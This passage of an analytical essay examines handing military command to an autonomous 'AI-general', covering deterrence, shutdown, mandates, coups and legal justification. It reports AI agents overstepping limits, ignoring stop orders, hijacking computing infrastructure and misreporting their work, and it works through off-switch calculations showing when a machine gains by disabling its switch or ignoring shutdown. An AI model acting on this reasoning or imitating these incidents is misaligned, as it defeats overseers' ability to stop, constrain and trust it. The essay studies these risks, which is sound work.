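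Critics replied quickly. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, and O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Lowther and McGiffin later objected that such criticism confuses their plan with a general AI, which they oppose, and wrote that their approach "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority". That is true of the targets, which the president chooses in advance, but in automatic mode software would still decide whether an attack was happening and which scenario it resembled.

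Schwartz and Horowitz review the wider case against automated launch. Software fails in ways its makers do not expect, as when a flight-control program contributed to fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Its output can also reflect the fears of the people who supply its data. The Soviet program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike from selective information that confirmed what Soviet officials already believed, which contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. Hackers are another danger. In one scenario from wargames run by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack.

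A more basic problem with the argument from speed is that retaliation does not have to be fast if the means of retaliation survive, and American submarines at sea would probably survive a surprise attack. An attack with six minutes' warning does threaten the president and the communications that carry an order, but surviving commanders with authority to act could respond hours later, after checking what had happened. Lowther and McGiffin consider stronger retaliatory forces but object that this option means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. A dead hand that fires when missiles are already on their way would not prevent those deaths either, unless the threat of it deterred the attack.

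### Do people believe an automated threat?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. In their experiments, British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first issued a vague warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Participants then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of the threat, Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. British and American intelligence confirmed that the order or the AI system was in place.

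The participants were members of the public in two of the studies and Members of Parliament (MPs) in the third. The MPs read both forms of the explicit threat, in random order, while each member of the public read only one. The table compares the automated threat with the one that Putin controlled.

| Study | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat | Fear of an accidental launch |
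|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, not significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 0.6 points higher, not significant | About 9 points lower | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The first study stated outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The other two left this out because a real system might include an override. This omission made them harder tests and may explain why the effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer significant in the second study.

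The MPs' answers do not fit well with the theory that automation makes people give way by convincing them that Russia would really launch. Automation made the MPs less willing to defy the threat, but they thought a launch hardly more likely, at 39.1 percent compared with 38.5 percent without automation. Even in the first study, the perceived chance of a launch accounted for only a little over a quarter of the effect on willingness to defy. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to the public.

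In the deterrence calculation, automation raised p by 35 points. The largest gain in these experiments was 12 points, and among the people closest to real decisions it was less than one point. The MPs read that the system was switched on and would launch automatically, but on average they put the chance of a launch below 40 percent. They may have suspected that Putin could still stop it. A real government would have more trouble convincing its enemy, because the enemy's own agencies might not confirm that the system was on.

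Explicit threats also had drawbacks for the side that made them. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. Automation did not add significantly to these reactions, but it increased the public's fear of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear could discourage a government from building such a system, or frighten its enemy into backing down.

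The experiments concern a machine that would use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion. They are weaker evidence about a machine that retaliates after a nuclear attack, where the threat is easier to believe anyway. They are also more worrying than the usual defence of a dead hand, because an invader could use such a machine to make its threats more credible, just as a country protecting itself could. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that states build these systems.

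### Why an AI-general is a weaker commitment

Perimeter and the American proposal each follow a plan fixed in advance, but an AI-general would decide for itself whether and how to retaliate. That matters for deterrence because Schelling's argument depends on removing choice, and an AI-general only moves the choice from a president to a machine.

Suppose Belmark has destroyed half of Arvania's cities and offers to stop there. An AI-general with orders to secure the best outcome for Arvania would compare its options. Retaliating would kill millions in Belmark and probably lead to the destruction of Arvania's remaining cities, while accepting the offer would save those cities. The system would hold back, for the same reason Belmark hoped the president would. Schwartz and Horowitz's point that computers do not care about losses does not apply to machines programmed to weigh them, and a machine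 that runs a whole war has to weigh them constantly.

The system's threat to retaliate might even be less credible than the president's. Belmark could not rule out that she would retaliate out of anger or grief, but a system that considers only future consequences would have no reason to take revenge. Its makers could give it a tendency toward revenge, or train it on human writing that contains plenty of revenge, but Belmark would have to guess how much this affected its decisions.

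Arvania could solve the problem by adding a fixed rule that the system must retaliate after a nuclear attack, even if it judges another response better. The AI-general would then be a doomsday machine for that decision. The rule would need an exact trigger, and an enemy who knew it could stay just below it. For instance, an enemy could drop four bombs without triggering Kahn's machine. If the trigger were vaguer, such as "a major nuclear attack", the system would have to interpret it and would have discretion again. With the rest of Arvania's cities at stake, it might decide that an attack was not major enough to require retaliation. Discretion would let the system respond to attacks that a fixed rule misses, but it would make the threat of retaliation less believable.

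An AI-general might still frighten an enemy in the way the second mountaineer does. The language models in the simulated crises often escalated, and the same model could give different answers to the same question. Belmark might avoid provoking such a system because nobody knows what it would do. But the threat works only if Belmark is safer when it does not attack. Suppose Belmark expects a 95 percent chance of a launch if it attacks, and a 30 percent chance during the crisis even if it does not. Attacking then adds only 65 percentage points to the risk, so the extra expected damage is 65, which is less than the gain of 70. Attacking is therefore worthwhile again, even though the machine is as likely to retaliate as in the first calculation.

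## Whether a state could keep control of the system

A commander whose next move nobody can predict would worry Arvania as much as it would worry Belmark. Arvania's cabinet would want a way to overrule such a system before letting it run the country's wars. The obvious way is a veto, but if ministers can use it in time, they have the last word and the system is no longer an AI-general, and if they can't, they don't control the system.

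Suppose the system decides to bomb Belmark's airfields, and the aircraft need 40 minutes to get there. If the president has 30 of those minutes, the evidence and a list of alternatives, she makes the decision herself, as in mosaic warfare. If she gets only a map and a cancel button 30 seconds before the bombs fall, she can stop the raid but has no basis for deciding whether to. She is then worse placed than the human partner in the Modern War Institute's chess example, who adds nothing at that speed despite having watched the game from the start.

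The dilemma depends partly on how the two arrangements are defined, and a state could mix them. It could keep a veto over slow decisions, such as moving a brigade over three days, and give it up for fast ones, such as hitting missile launchers before they move. But the fast decisions could settle the slow ones. If the system destroyed an enemy's launchers half an hour before the cabinet met, the war would already have begun, and the cabinet could decide only how to fight it.

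In September 2026 a UN scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A state with a pure AI-general would have deliberately given up the ability to stop it. The state could still try to direct and constrain the system beforehand by writing a mandate, limiting the forces it commands and setting up other machines to check its decisions. It could also keep a switch to stop the system in an emergency, though the system would then not quite be a pure AI-general.

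### A mandate written in advance

Arvania's mandate might require the system to hold the east bank of a river, to strike nothing more than 50 kilometres inside Belmark, and to stop after 14 days unless the cabinet renews its authority. Ministers would have time to exercise judgement over these terms. They could debate them for weeks, take legal advice and test them in simulations.

The 50-kilometre limit has the same weakness as a fixed trigger for retaliation. Belmark could put its artillery rockets 60 kilometres back and shell the river bank from there. If the ministers had added a self-defence exception to cover this, the system would decide when it applied.

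The expiry date is in effect a periodic veto. With a 14-day mandate, the cabinet decides 26 times a year whether the system may continue. A one-day mandate is close to mosaic warfare, and a one-year mandate is close to a pure AI-general. An interval of a week or two gives ministers time to learn what is happening, which a 30-second veto doesn't.

How they can use that knowledge depends on what the system has done in the meantime. If it starts an offensive on the thirteenth day, the cabinet meets on the fourteenth with 30,000 soldiers on the far side of the river, and refusing to renew could mean losing them. The thirteenth may simply be the best day to attack, so the timing need not be a trick. Belmark may also learn the date of the meeting and attack that morning.

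Human governments have also used legal arguments to continue military operations past a time limit. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. When the 60 days ran out during the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" and carried on. A language model could produce the same argument, and with an AI-general, no Congress or press corps could contest it before the next raid.

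### Limits on the forces it commands

A state could connect the system to only part of its armed forces, which would limit what the system could do even if it misunderstood its mandate. Arvania might keep its longest-range missiles on a separate network, have human quartermasters release ammunition one week's supply at a time, and leave the southern brigades under a human general.

American banks have started to do something similar with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report published by Business Standard, cites unnamed sources who said that banks were separating agents from critical systems, limiting how long they can keep working, and keeping passwords and records out of their reach. A bank can do this without losing much because few of its agents need access to everything.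 A state that withholds half its missiles from an AI commander may lose a war because the system cannot use them.

The limit also applies only to Arvania's forces, so it works best in a war that would stay small without it. With 300 missiles instead of 2,000, the system could still hit the radars that Belmark uses to watch for a nuclear attack, and nothing in Arvania's arrangements would limit Belmark's response.

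If a state limits which forces the system controls, people still command the rest. But if those people rely on the system's reports to follow the war, a forecast that a defensive line will collapse within days may persuade them to hand over their own brigades. They could refuse, but the pressure to lift the limits would be greatest when the war was going badly.

Technical barriers can also fail. In July 2026 hundreds of agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about such failures, said in November that the agents had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents, and it employs some of the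 world's best engineers. Requiring a person to turn a key in the missile silo is a more reliable limit than a network setting, but it again gives a person the power to refuse a launch.

### Machines that check machines

Hill and Blair propose that independently built AI systems check one another. They borrow the idea from field artillery, where a battery fires only when separately calculated firing data match within a set tolerance, and call it calibration by consensus. They also propose calibration by disagreement, modelled on how gunners correct their aim. Gunners expect the first round to miss and use the size of the miss to adjust the next one. Similarly, conflicting recommendations from AI systems would point to a bias or a fault in the data, and people would step in to find it.

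Checking one AI system's answers against another's could work well for questions with one right answer, such as whether a bridge will carry a tank. Two teams of gunners agree if their figures put the shell within a few metres of the same spot, and they can fire a trial shot and adjust. There is no similar tolerance for comparing war plans, and an army can't fight a trial war first. If one system recommends a blockade and another recommends talks, both may be working correctly but giving different weight to a month of peace.

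Requiring several systems to agree could also filter out the original plans that make such systems attractive. If each of three systems independently has a 30 percent chance of coming up with a particular plan as original as Grant's at Vicksburg, all three will find it less than 3 percent of the time, so the requirement will usually block it. Asking the other systems to judge the plan would be better than requiring them to come up with it themselves, though they might still reject a surprising plan, as Sherman objected to Grant's.

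As with sensors, the checks would fail if the checkers shared an error. In Hill and Blair's design, a commander receives the surviving recommendation, and a human steps in when the checkers disagree. A pure AI-general has no human in either role, so its designers would have to decide in advance how to handle disagreement, perhaps by following the majority or choosing the least violent option. Choosing the least violent option makes sense when a radar signal is doubtful, but not when an invasion has reached the capital.

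### Shutting it down

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an AI agent look through her email and told it not to act without her approval. The agent had worked properly for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction appears to have dropped out of the agent's working memory as it condensed the mail. It began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

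She lost some email. This is only one case, but it shows the difference between two ways to shut a system down. An order to stop works only if the system receives it and acts on it. Cutting the power works either way, as long as someone can reach the machine. A military system would probably run in several protected places so that an enemy couldn't destroy it with one missile, which would also make it harder for its own government to switch off.

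Somebody must also notice the problem. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. Arvania's cabinet would notice an air raid much sooner, but it might miss a gradual change in the system's goals.

If Arvania has dissolved its general staff, switching the system off in the middle of a battle leaves forty thousand soldiers without a plan. The banks in the Reuters report are preparing backups to keep operations running if they have to shut an agent down. The military equivalent would be a shadow staff of officers who follow the whole war and can take over within the hour. They would be expensive, and they would have to practise command without being in command. Officers informed enough to take over could also advise the president on a veto, so Arvania would have less reason to give the veto up.

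Any safeguard against false shutdown orders also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. If Belmark could send Arvania's system a convincing order to stop, it could disable Arvania's command at the start of an attack, which is easier than destroying it. Arvania could require secret codes and divide them among several ministers, but if those ministers died in the attack, their successors would be unable to shut the system down.

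### The off-switch game

A sufficiently capable system might also prevent people from using the switch, even without a fear of death, because a machine that is switched off can't achieve its objective. Staying on is therefore useful for nearly any objective, including winning a war for Arvania. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone.

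In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and let a human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The three choices have these average values:

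Act without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch itself off: 0

Let the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because she allows its action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot also learns about her values from whether she uses the off switch. They prove that deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, so it doesn't need a rule that forces it to obey.

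The proof depends on the human choosing correctly. If the president is instead right with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6q − 8(1 − q), which is positive only if she is right more than 57 percent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for robots that are more confident in the action.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring to a president who is always right | How often she must be right for deferring to be best |
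|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 57% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90% |

A president with 30 seconds to decide and an unfamiliar map may do no better than a coin toss. If so, a robot that is 60 percent confident that an action is right would do better to switch itself off than to ask her, and one that is 80 or 95 percent confident would do better to act without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car driving a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the child to have an off switch. Ministers who know little about the war and have no time to learn are in much the same position.

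Delay has a similar effect. At 95 percent confidence, the robot gains only one point by asking even a perfect president. If she needs an hour to answer, and Arvania would lose two points because Belmark would use that hour to move its launchers, the robot would do better not to ask. The mathematics therefore supports the switch for slow decisions with a well-informed human, which are the decisions where a state could have kept its veto.

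The designers can't solve this by making the system very unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot became less useful when it was more uncertain than the evidence justified, and that the loss grew with the number of available actions, which is very large for a military commander. They also studied only a single decision in which the human was the only source of information about her preferences. A robot that could learn about them another way might disable its off switch first, gather the information, and then decide.

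Later work has made these conditions more exact. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem so that the human knows the value of the action and the robot doesn't. In war, neither knows whether a strike will turn out well, though the president may know better what Arvania wants and the system may know better where Belmark's brigades are. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a human with limited ability to reason. In that case, the robot's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to leave the switch alone.

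The game can also represent a forged order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a human who presses the switch for a reason from a bolt of lightning, which carries no information about the action. Belmark would be worse than lightning, because it would stop the actions that are good for Arvania and allow the bad ones. With the original numbers, deferring to Belmark is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. If the system were 95 percent confident that its action was good and put the chance of forgery above about one in ten, it would do better to ignore every order to stop, even if a genuine order would always be right.

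Engineers would therefore want to train the system to recognise forged orders, and that training may have side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had prepared to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never did so. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions.

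The game describes an idealized machine that weighs every choice by its expected value, but current language models aren't built that way. A language model might accept shutdown because its training rewarded obedience, or resist it for reasons the game doesn't model.

### How well models kept to their permissions in 2026

Whether a mandate would hold depends partly on whether models respect limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of AI agents on 286 simulated tasks, based on 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The agents could finish each task within their authority, but nothing physically prevented them from exceeding it. They did something unauthorised in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. Across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and supporting software, the rate ranged from 10.5 to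 26.6 percent. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

The agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary working pressures, compared with 17.6 percent when the researchers had planted malicious material. So Arvania's system could exceed its mandate without any interference from Belmark. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. This is a correlation, and the agents may have consulted more often on tasks with clearer limits. But if consulting does help, a pure AI-general would not benefit, because it would have nobody to consult during the war.

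Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents stronger temptations. Each of their 648 tasks had a permitted route that took some effort and an attractive shortcut that wasn't permitted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five of Alibaba's Qwen models, which all completed at least 90 percent of the tasks, broke a limit in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Weaker models broke fewer limits, partly because they did less. Llama 4 Maverick broke one in 3 percent of runs but completed only 27 percent of the tasks. Using a smaller model wouldn't help much either, since the smallest Qwen model broke limits about as often as one a hundred times its size.

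Some of the limits were on time, which makes them relevant to expiry dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept working past the intended end on about 20 percent of the tasks, and the other models did so on 0.5 to 22 percent.

Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in normal use. Some of the limits were only implied by professional norms, and a written mandate would be clearer. When people checked 20 of the tasks, they judged the permitted route workable in only 70 percent. In a broader analysis, though, at least one model completed 86 percent of the tasks without breaking any limit. Most of the tasks were office work. It is hard to say whether a war would produce more violations, but it would offer many shortcuts, such as flying through a neutral country's airspace.

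OpenAI found the same problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercial model it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

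The second fault would matter more for an AI-general. A shadow staff, a cabinet that has to renew a mandate and an engineer looking for faults would all rely on the system's account of its own actions, unless they had other ways to check that account.

Jain said that developers face a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Armies face the same difficulty with officers, whom they want to show initiative but also to stay within their orders. A company can deal with the trade-off by delaying a product. A state that believed its enemy was about to deploy a better system would find it harder to wait and might accept a model that a software company had rejected.

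### Whose army it would be

Even if the system followed its mandate perfectly, there would still be the question of who writes the mandate. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to have lawmakers dragged out of the chamber, which Yoon disputed. The soldiers didn't remove them, the lawmakers voted to end martial law, and it was over within hours.

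Officers can refuse an unlawful order, delay it or pretend not to understand it. A ruler who wants to use the army against his own parliament therefore needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may expose the plan. With an AI-general that accepts its mandate as given, whoever could change the mandate could redirect the entire command at once, without having to persuade any officers.

That person might be the head of government, who already has lawful access. It might be an engineer who has trained the system to favour a particular person under conditions that no test covers. Or it might be an intelligence chief who has kept a copy of the access codes. A clause forbidding operations inside Arvania's borders would not restrain any of them if they could delete it. Such a coup would be easier if the system were better aligned, in the sense of reliably doing what its controller wants.

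Human refusal has failed too. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and imprisoned him, and other officers led the army into the city. Refusal is most useful when many people refuse at once, and a ruler can prevent that by choosing officers for loyalty.

If human soldiers still carry out an AI-general's orders, they can refuse some of them. A tank crew can decline to fire on a crowd, for example. But soldiers might not realize they were taking part in a coup. The system could order one unit to close a bridge, a second to guard a television station and a third to escort a minister to safety, and give each a plausible reason. A human general who planned the same operation would need a staff who understood it, and someone on that staff might object. If machines also did the fighting, no soldiers would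 be in a position to refuse.

A designer could respond by teaching the system to refuse unlawful orders. It might do so more reliably than an officer who is afraid and has a family. Some language models already refuse certain requests, as Touchent found when he asked directly about nuclear strikes. But in a constitutional crisis, both sides usually claim that the law is with them, so the system would have to decide who the lawful government was. If it could reject its government's orders on those grounds, the government wouldn't fully control it.

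One compromise is to let the system refuse orders to attack but never orders to stop. This blocks a coup that needs the army to act, but not one that needs the army to stand still while a private militia takes the capital.

Another safeguard is to require several officials to approve any change to the mandate. Suppose the president, the speaker of parliament and the chief justice each hold a key, and each has a 10 percent chance of abusing it. If one key is enough, the chance of misuse is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. If all three are required, it falls to 0.1 percent, but any one of them can block an honest change, including an order to make peace, and there is a 27 percent chance that at least one would. If two of the three are required, both risks are about 3 percent. These figures assume that the three act independently. In a country where one party chooses all of them, the three keys may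 work like one. In China, purges have left only two men on the commission that controls the army.

There are also reasons to think that coups would remain difficult. After seizing the capital, a new ruler would still need police, tax collectors and power-station engineers to turn up for work. Plotters would also have to trust the AI. If they had pushed aside the human officers, few people would be left to restrain it, and the army might end up obeying nobody. A civilian government could see an AI-general as protection against its own generals, who couldn't overthrow it with troops they no longer commanded. That would lower the risk of a coup by generals but raise the risk of one by politicians, so the overall effect would depend on which group had been the greater danger.

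### A state that needs fewer people

People could also lose control gradually, without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve their people largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. A government that needs a motivated army drawn from the whole population has a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to put up with him. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to make governments serve their people. If machines did the work and the fighting, governments would have much less to lose by ignoring their citizens.

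*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments rely largely on oil income instead of taxes on their citizens' work. The paper's claim that most people in such countries live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have shared a good deal of the wealth while keeping most of the power. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and remains one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens' taxes that helped to create them, at least for some decades.

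Military history gives the argument mixed support. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. But both still needed volunteers and taxpayers, so they don't show what would happen to a state that needed neither. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A society whose economy and politics were breaking down might struggle to keep building chips and power stations.

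An AI-general would contribute little to this process by itself, because replacing generals saves almost no labour. Arvania's government would still have to keep its soldiers willing to serve, unless machines took over their work as well.

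## Whether the delegation could be justified

Soldiers who go to war on a machine's orders could reasonably ask why a machine made that decision. Their government could answer that the machine judges better than ministers do, that the enemy has left no choice, or that parliament agreed to the arrangement in advance. (Deterrence is a separate argument, and it supports a fixed rule of retaliation better than a machine with discretion.)

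### A machine that judges better

1. A state should leave each decision about war to whoever makes it best.
2. A machine free of fear, vanity and fatigue would decide better than human leaders.
3. So the state should leave decisions about war to the machine.

In support of the second premise, Phillips (2021) writes in *The Automation of Authority* that he finds it hard to imagine a sufficiently competent machine, free of human influence, starting the Iraq War. He also thinks a machine might take the rule that war must be a last resort more seriously than people do, and so rarely fight. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, also accept that algorithms could make decisions on force more accurate, but warn of harmful consequences.

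Whether the delegation could be justified depends a lot on what "sufficiently competent" means. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British intelligence agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An AI system that relied on those reports could have made the same mistake, even if emotion played no part in its decisions.

Fear can also prevent wars. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared a nuclear war, and both made concessions. A machine could give that risk its proper weight without feeling anything, but only if its makers had set the weight correctly. In *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded*, Harper (2024) sees some promise in AI for preventing harm but also expects opportunistic wars and missed opportunities for peace.

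Even if the second premise is true, it may justify only using the AI as an adviser. A president can listen to a machine that judges better than she does and still keep the right to refuse its advice. To justify taking away that right, one would also have to show that her refusals do more harm than good.

### How many crises a test would need

A government could try to establish the machine's superiority by testing it. Suppose the machine goes through n crises that are independent of each other and typical of those it will face, and it never starts an unjustified war. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives

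(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A machine with a higher failure rate than this would probably have failed at least once, so the government can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. A single failure raises the number of crises it needs by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Crises needed with no failures | Crises needed with one failure |
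|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 | about 95 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic dataset, lists roughly 500 international crises since the end of the First World War. At that rate, a machine responsible for every crisis in the world would take about 600 years to handle 3,000.

A defender could fairly reply that the machine only has to do better than human leaders. If they start an unjustified war in one crisis out of 20, a record of 60 crises without one would be enough evidence, although most countries face fewer than that in a century. But a machine that never fought would pass this test, so the government would also have to count the times the machine failed to fight when it should have. If a country should use force in one crisis out of 50, the machine would have to go through about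 3,000 crises to face 60 of that kind.

Simulations can produce enough trials, but the trials aren't independent. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from language models, but these came from only 151 scenarios. Even if every answer had been acceptable, the test would have been closer to 151 trials than to 380,000, and 151 trials without a failure can only rule out failure rates above about 2 percent (3/151) with 95 percent confidence. Replaying historical crises is also a poor test because a language model has probably read how they ended. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure, which is difficult because nobody can rerun events to see whether an armoured column the system bombed would have turned back.

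Human leaders have never passed such a test either, but they can claim authority because people chose them. The argument that an AI system has better judgement doesn't provide that basis for authority, so the argument depends entirely on evidence that no state is likely to have.

### An enemy that has already delegated

1. A state may do what it must to defend its people against aggression.
2. Belmark has put an AI-general in command, and a human command would lose to it.
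3. Only an AI-general of its own would save Arvania from losing.
4. So Arvania may put an AI-general in command.

In *Delegating war initiation to machines*, Deeks (2024) observes that states may come to see autonomy as necessary against hypersonic missiles and other forms of "hyperwar". She adds that using autonomy to initiate force may in effect hand a machine the decision to start a war.

The argument doesn't justify delegation by an aggressor. If Arvania started the war to take Belmark's land, losing the war would be no injustice, and Arvania could stop fighting. If Arvania is the defender, the third premise is the weakest, because Arvania might survive without delegating, through automatic missile defences, forces that can withstand a first strike, or allies. A hypersonic missile may leave six minutes to respond, but that doesn't justify letting a machine set the war aims or decide in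 the third month whether to accept a ceasefire.

Decisions made quickly at the start of a conflict may determine the slower strategic decisions that follow. But this supports letting an AI system command for the first hour and having humans take command back afterwards. A state that can do that has not appointed a pure AI-general, because it has not handed over all strategic decisions.

Belmark can make the same argument about Arvania. In the table, Arvania's number comes first, and a higher number means a better result for the country it belongs to.

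| | Belmark keeps human command | Belmark delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Arvania keeps human command** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Arvania delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Belmark does, Arvania gets more by delegating, and Belmark is in the same position. Both therefore delegate and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had delegated. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each government's reasoning is sound but the result is worse for both.

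Delegating alone is worth 4 only if the machine works. If it is worth only 2.5, because an untested system may start a war nobody wanted, neither country gains by going first, and each would delegate only if it expected the other to. If Arvania cited necessity, it would then have a duty to find out whether its fear that Belmark will delegate is correct, and to offer Belmark an agreement if it is not. The offer may fail, since satellites can't show whether a person or a machine is in command. But Arvania could hardly claim it had no alternative if it never made the offer.

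### Necessity under the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can also authorise force. Customary law also requires force in self-defence to be necessary, meaning that peaceful means would not have been enough, and proportionate to the attack.

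This idea of necessity is narrower than the one in the argument about a delegating enemy. Belmark's choice of an AI-general is not an armed attack, so it gives Arvania no right to strike. But the Charter doesn't stop Arvania from building its own system, because it regulates the use of force without specifying who in a government must decide on it.

States disagree about whether they may use force before an attack lands. Those that believe they may usually rely on a letter that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. He required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

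A machine's speed weakens the case for striking first under Webster's standard, even though his wording seems to describe the very situation in which a machine is needed. If Arvania's ministers need an hour to respond, they may have to act while Belmark's missiles are still on the ground. A system that responds in a second can wait until the missiles are in the air, when Belmark's intentions are far less doubtful. In the bridge crisis, a 60 percent forecast and a column that had halted two kilometres away would have been a poor basis for calling an attack imminent.

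Lawyers disagree about whether Arvania has broken Article 2(4) if the system attacks by mistake. According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, most writers think a breach requires intent. Of the few who specify the kind of intent, most require hostile intent towards the state that was hit. In 1999, for example, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. On this view, the bombing did not breach the article because the United States meant to hit Yugoslavia.

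Buchan rejects the requirement of intent. He points out that China told the Security Council that the bombing broke international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq called it a violation of the Charter. None of them named Article 2(4), so the evidence is suggestive at best. But his conclusion has a practical advantage in the case of an AI-general. If the law required hostile intent, a government could say that it never meant to attack anyone and that the system made the decision, which would give ministers a reason to know less about their own wars. Even if intent were required, a cabinet that tells a machine to fight whenever it sees fit has arguably intended whatever wars follow.

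### Consent in advance

1. A legislature may authorise the use of force in advance, under general rules.
2. A mandate for an AI-general is a general rule of this kind.
3. So a war that the system starts within its mandate has the people's authority.

Legislatures sometimes authorise force in general terms. In September 2001 the US Congress allowed the president to use force against those "he determines" were responsible for that month's attacks. Four presidents relied on this authorisation, including for a war against Islamic State, a group that took that name more than a decade later. Germany's Basic Law goes further towards automation. The Bundestag normally has to declare a state of defence by a two-thirds majority, but if an armed attack leaves the authorities unable to act at once, the declaration counts as made when the attack began.

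In both cases, people still decide what to do next. The German rule changes the legal situation, for instance by putting the armed forces under the chancellor, but it does not order a counter-attack. The American text lets the president choose the enemy and the timing, and voters and Congress can hold the president to account. A mandate for an AI-general would remove that accountable person from the decision.

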